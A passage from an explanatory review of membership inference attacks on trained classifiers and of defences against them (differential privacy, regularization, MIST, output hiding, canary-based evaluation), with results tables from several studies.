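| CIFAR-10, last layer of a pretrained network | 650 | 0.86 | 67% |
| Census income | 1,026 | 1.43 | 76% |
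| Shopping, last layer of a pretrained network | 2,580 | 1.84 | 82% |

Differential privacy would have required noise at each of these levels, so models trained without it keep more of their accuracy. But the table does not guarantee near-chance attacks. At every stricter level, the calculated noise was the same as for differential privacy, because the proof loses most of the benefit of random data once it has to account for noise. The formula is also not useful for whole networks, since √(d/n) is about 167 with 11 million weights (d) and batches of 400 (n).

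The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the weights, the averaged gradient of every step and the population. Leemann and colleagues exclude an attacker who can insert records into the training data, and they don't aim to protect extreme outliers. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who knows the other training records, because without noise that attacker could subtract their gradients from the total and see what is left.

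The theorem's most important limitation is that it excludes outliers. It needs an upper limit on how unusual a record's gradient may be, but the experiments set this limit to the value for a typical record, and the most exposed patients in medical data are probably not typical. The proof also relies on the central limit theorem, so without noise it has the same gap as the example of the clinic that published an exact average weight. It seems best to read this result as an explanation of why ordinary training often leaks little about ordinary records, and to rely on differential privacy for the rest.

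### Medical models trained with differential privacy

Knolle and colleagues found that attacks could recognize a few patients almost perfectly. They then used differential privacy to retrain two of their diagnostic models, one that classified electrocardiograms and one that estimated breast density from mammograms. They trained 200 models at each of several values of ε and again measured the attack's AUC for every patient.

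Smaller values of ε made the attack less successful across the patient population. In most settings, no patient's score exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores did.

The theorem still holds, because the guarantee covered single records while the attack targeted people. Adding or removing all of a patient's records can change the model more than adding or removing one. Applying the definition once per record turns ε into kε for someone with k records. At ε = 1, the limit on advantage is 0.46 for one record and 0.91 for three. The women in the mammography data have about 19 images each. Knolle and colleagues expected the violations for this reason and recommend accounting for privacy by patient, which means limiting the combined influence of each person's records.

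Luck probably explains part of the excess too. If the guarantee has roughly the Gaussian form, the AUC limit at ε = 1 is about 0.57 for the mammograms and 0.58 for the electrocardiograms. As calculated earlier, the highest score for a woman whose images had no effect would still average about 0.57. About one in 40 electrocardiograms that had no effect would also exceed their limit by chance.

The loss in diagnostic quality is harder to determine, because it depends on how carefully the developer tunes the training. Knolle and colleagues searched for good training settings only at ε = 100 and reused them at the stricter levels, and they think searching separately at each level would probably improve the diagnoses. They are optimistic that medical models can combine strong guarantees with good performance, citing other teams that lost little accuracy. They conclude that protecting every patient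 takes stronger differential privacy than researchers had thought.

### Defences that reduce overfitting

Most developers rely on less demanding measures that come with no guarantee. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on shopping records and CIFAR-10 in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*. The attacker used only a global threshold on the loss or on the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

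| Defence | Shopping, test accuracy | Shopping, advantage | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-10, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 0.139 | 87.9% | 0.221 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.104 | 87.9% | 0.220 |
| Weight penalty | 89.3% | 0.073 | 91.5% | 0.191 |
| Weight penalty and 25% dropout | 87.1% | 0.037 | 91.8% | 0.154 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.164 | 86.5% | 0.370 |
| Weight penalty, ten times as strong | 76.2% | 0.017 | 59.7% | 0.008 |
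| Differential privacy | 61.2% | 0.007 | 59.6% | 0.005 |

Early stopping barely reduced the leak on CIFAR-10, because the network already fitted 99.97% of its training pictures when training stopped. Label smoothing replaces the correct answer "100% cat" with something like "90% cat and a little of everything else". It made the leak worse on both datasets. Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs on training records.

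Differential privacy (ε = 2.38 on the shopping data and 4.95 on CIFAR-10) reduced the attack to chance but lowered the model's accuracy by over 25 points. The observed resistance is much better than ε alone guarantees, since an ε of 4.95 permits an advantage of up to 0.99. A strong weight penalty, which gives no guarantee, did about as well on CIFAR-10 at the same accuracy, because a model that learns this little has little to reveal.

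However, a global threshold is a weak test, and some calibrated attacks can be even weaker. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.49 on regularized CIFAR-10 networks, while full LiRA reached 0.66. A developer who ran only the offline attack would have wrongly concluded that regularization had solved the problem. Regularization did still help. Averaged over datasets and versions of LiRA, it cut the share of members found at very low false positive rates about sixfold, and adding pretraining raised the reduction to 28-fold.

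*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021) describes a defence that goes further and deliberately lowers training accuracy to the level of validation accuracy. It combines mix-up, which blends pairs of records, with a penalty that pulls the outputs on training records towards those on a validation set. Both changes to training narrowed the accuracy gap in the experiments described earlier. The validation records are protected as well, because the learner never fits them. However, the defence needs a validation set as large as the training set, and the model could otherwise have learned from those records.

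In these tests, which predate LiRA, the effect of the combined defence varied widely with the network. The best attack's advantage fell from 0.42 to 0.11 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.82 to 0.60 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. On the shopping data, mix-up lowered test accuracy too much, so Li and colleagues used the penalty alone.

*MIST* (2023), which proposes its own defence, later tested the combined defence against LiRA with 100 reference models and against CANARY, a newer attack that optimizes its queries. MIST trains several copies of a network on separate parts of the data, penalizes each copy for being more confident about its own records than the other copies are, and then averages the copies' weights. At similar test accuracy, the combined defence leaked more than MIST did.

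MIST did not stop the attacks either. Without a defence, the strongest attack found 12.8% of CIFAR-10 members and 36.9% of CIFAR-100 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With MIST and mix-up, it found 1.7% and 3.0%, and test accuracy fell by less than one point. Even with both defences, when members are rare, a CIFAR-100 picture that the attack flags is 30 times as likely to be a member as a picture chosen at random.

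### Defences that hide the output

Other defences change only the model's outputs. MemGuard, for example, slightly distorts the probabilities to confuse an attacker, but never changes the predicted class. In the *MIST* experiments, LiRA did better against MemGuard than against MIST. Khalil and colleagues propose pulling the scores of unusual records towards those of typical ones. On their network with dropout, this halved the attacker's advantage from 0.154 to 0.077 without affecting accuracy. However, they did not test an attacker who knew about the adjustment and could apply it to the reference models too.

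Returning only the predicted label is the extreme case. An attacker who sends the record itself once can then use only the gap attack. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the table, hiding the probabilities would lower the advantage from 0.22 to 0.12. A crafted query recovers much of the lost advantage. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the one-query attack of Peng and colleagues found at least 22 times as many members of a CIFAR-100 training set as earlier label-only attacks did with up to thousands of queries.

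### Testing defences on the most exposed records

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* argues that averaging an attack's results over a whole dataset gives a false sense of security, even when the attack is LiRA. In its extreme example, a defence publishes whether one particular person's record is in the training set and reveals nothing else. This defence would pass a test with 50,000 records, because no attack's true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by more than 0.002 percentage points.

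Aerni and colleagues add canaries, which are records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, to the training data and measure the attack only on them. They also adapt LiRA to each defence. In five case studies on CIFAR-10, using models with at least 88% test accuracy, the defences leaked about ten times as much as the standard evaluation indicated, and their ranking changed completely.

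DP-SGD gave the best protection, with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. None of the original evaluations of the five defences had compared them with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy, so the defences had outperformed a poorly tuned baseline. The CIFAR-10 model of Khalil and colleagues, at 59.6% accuracy, is also a poorly tuned baseline.

*MIST* reports the opposite result, with its own defence leaking less than DP-SGD at similar accuracy. But it counts how many members an attack finds in the whole dataset, without canaries. Both findings could be true if clipping mainly protects the few records with the largest gradients, because so few records hardly affect an average over the whole dataset.
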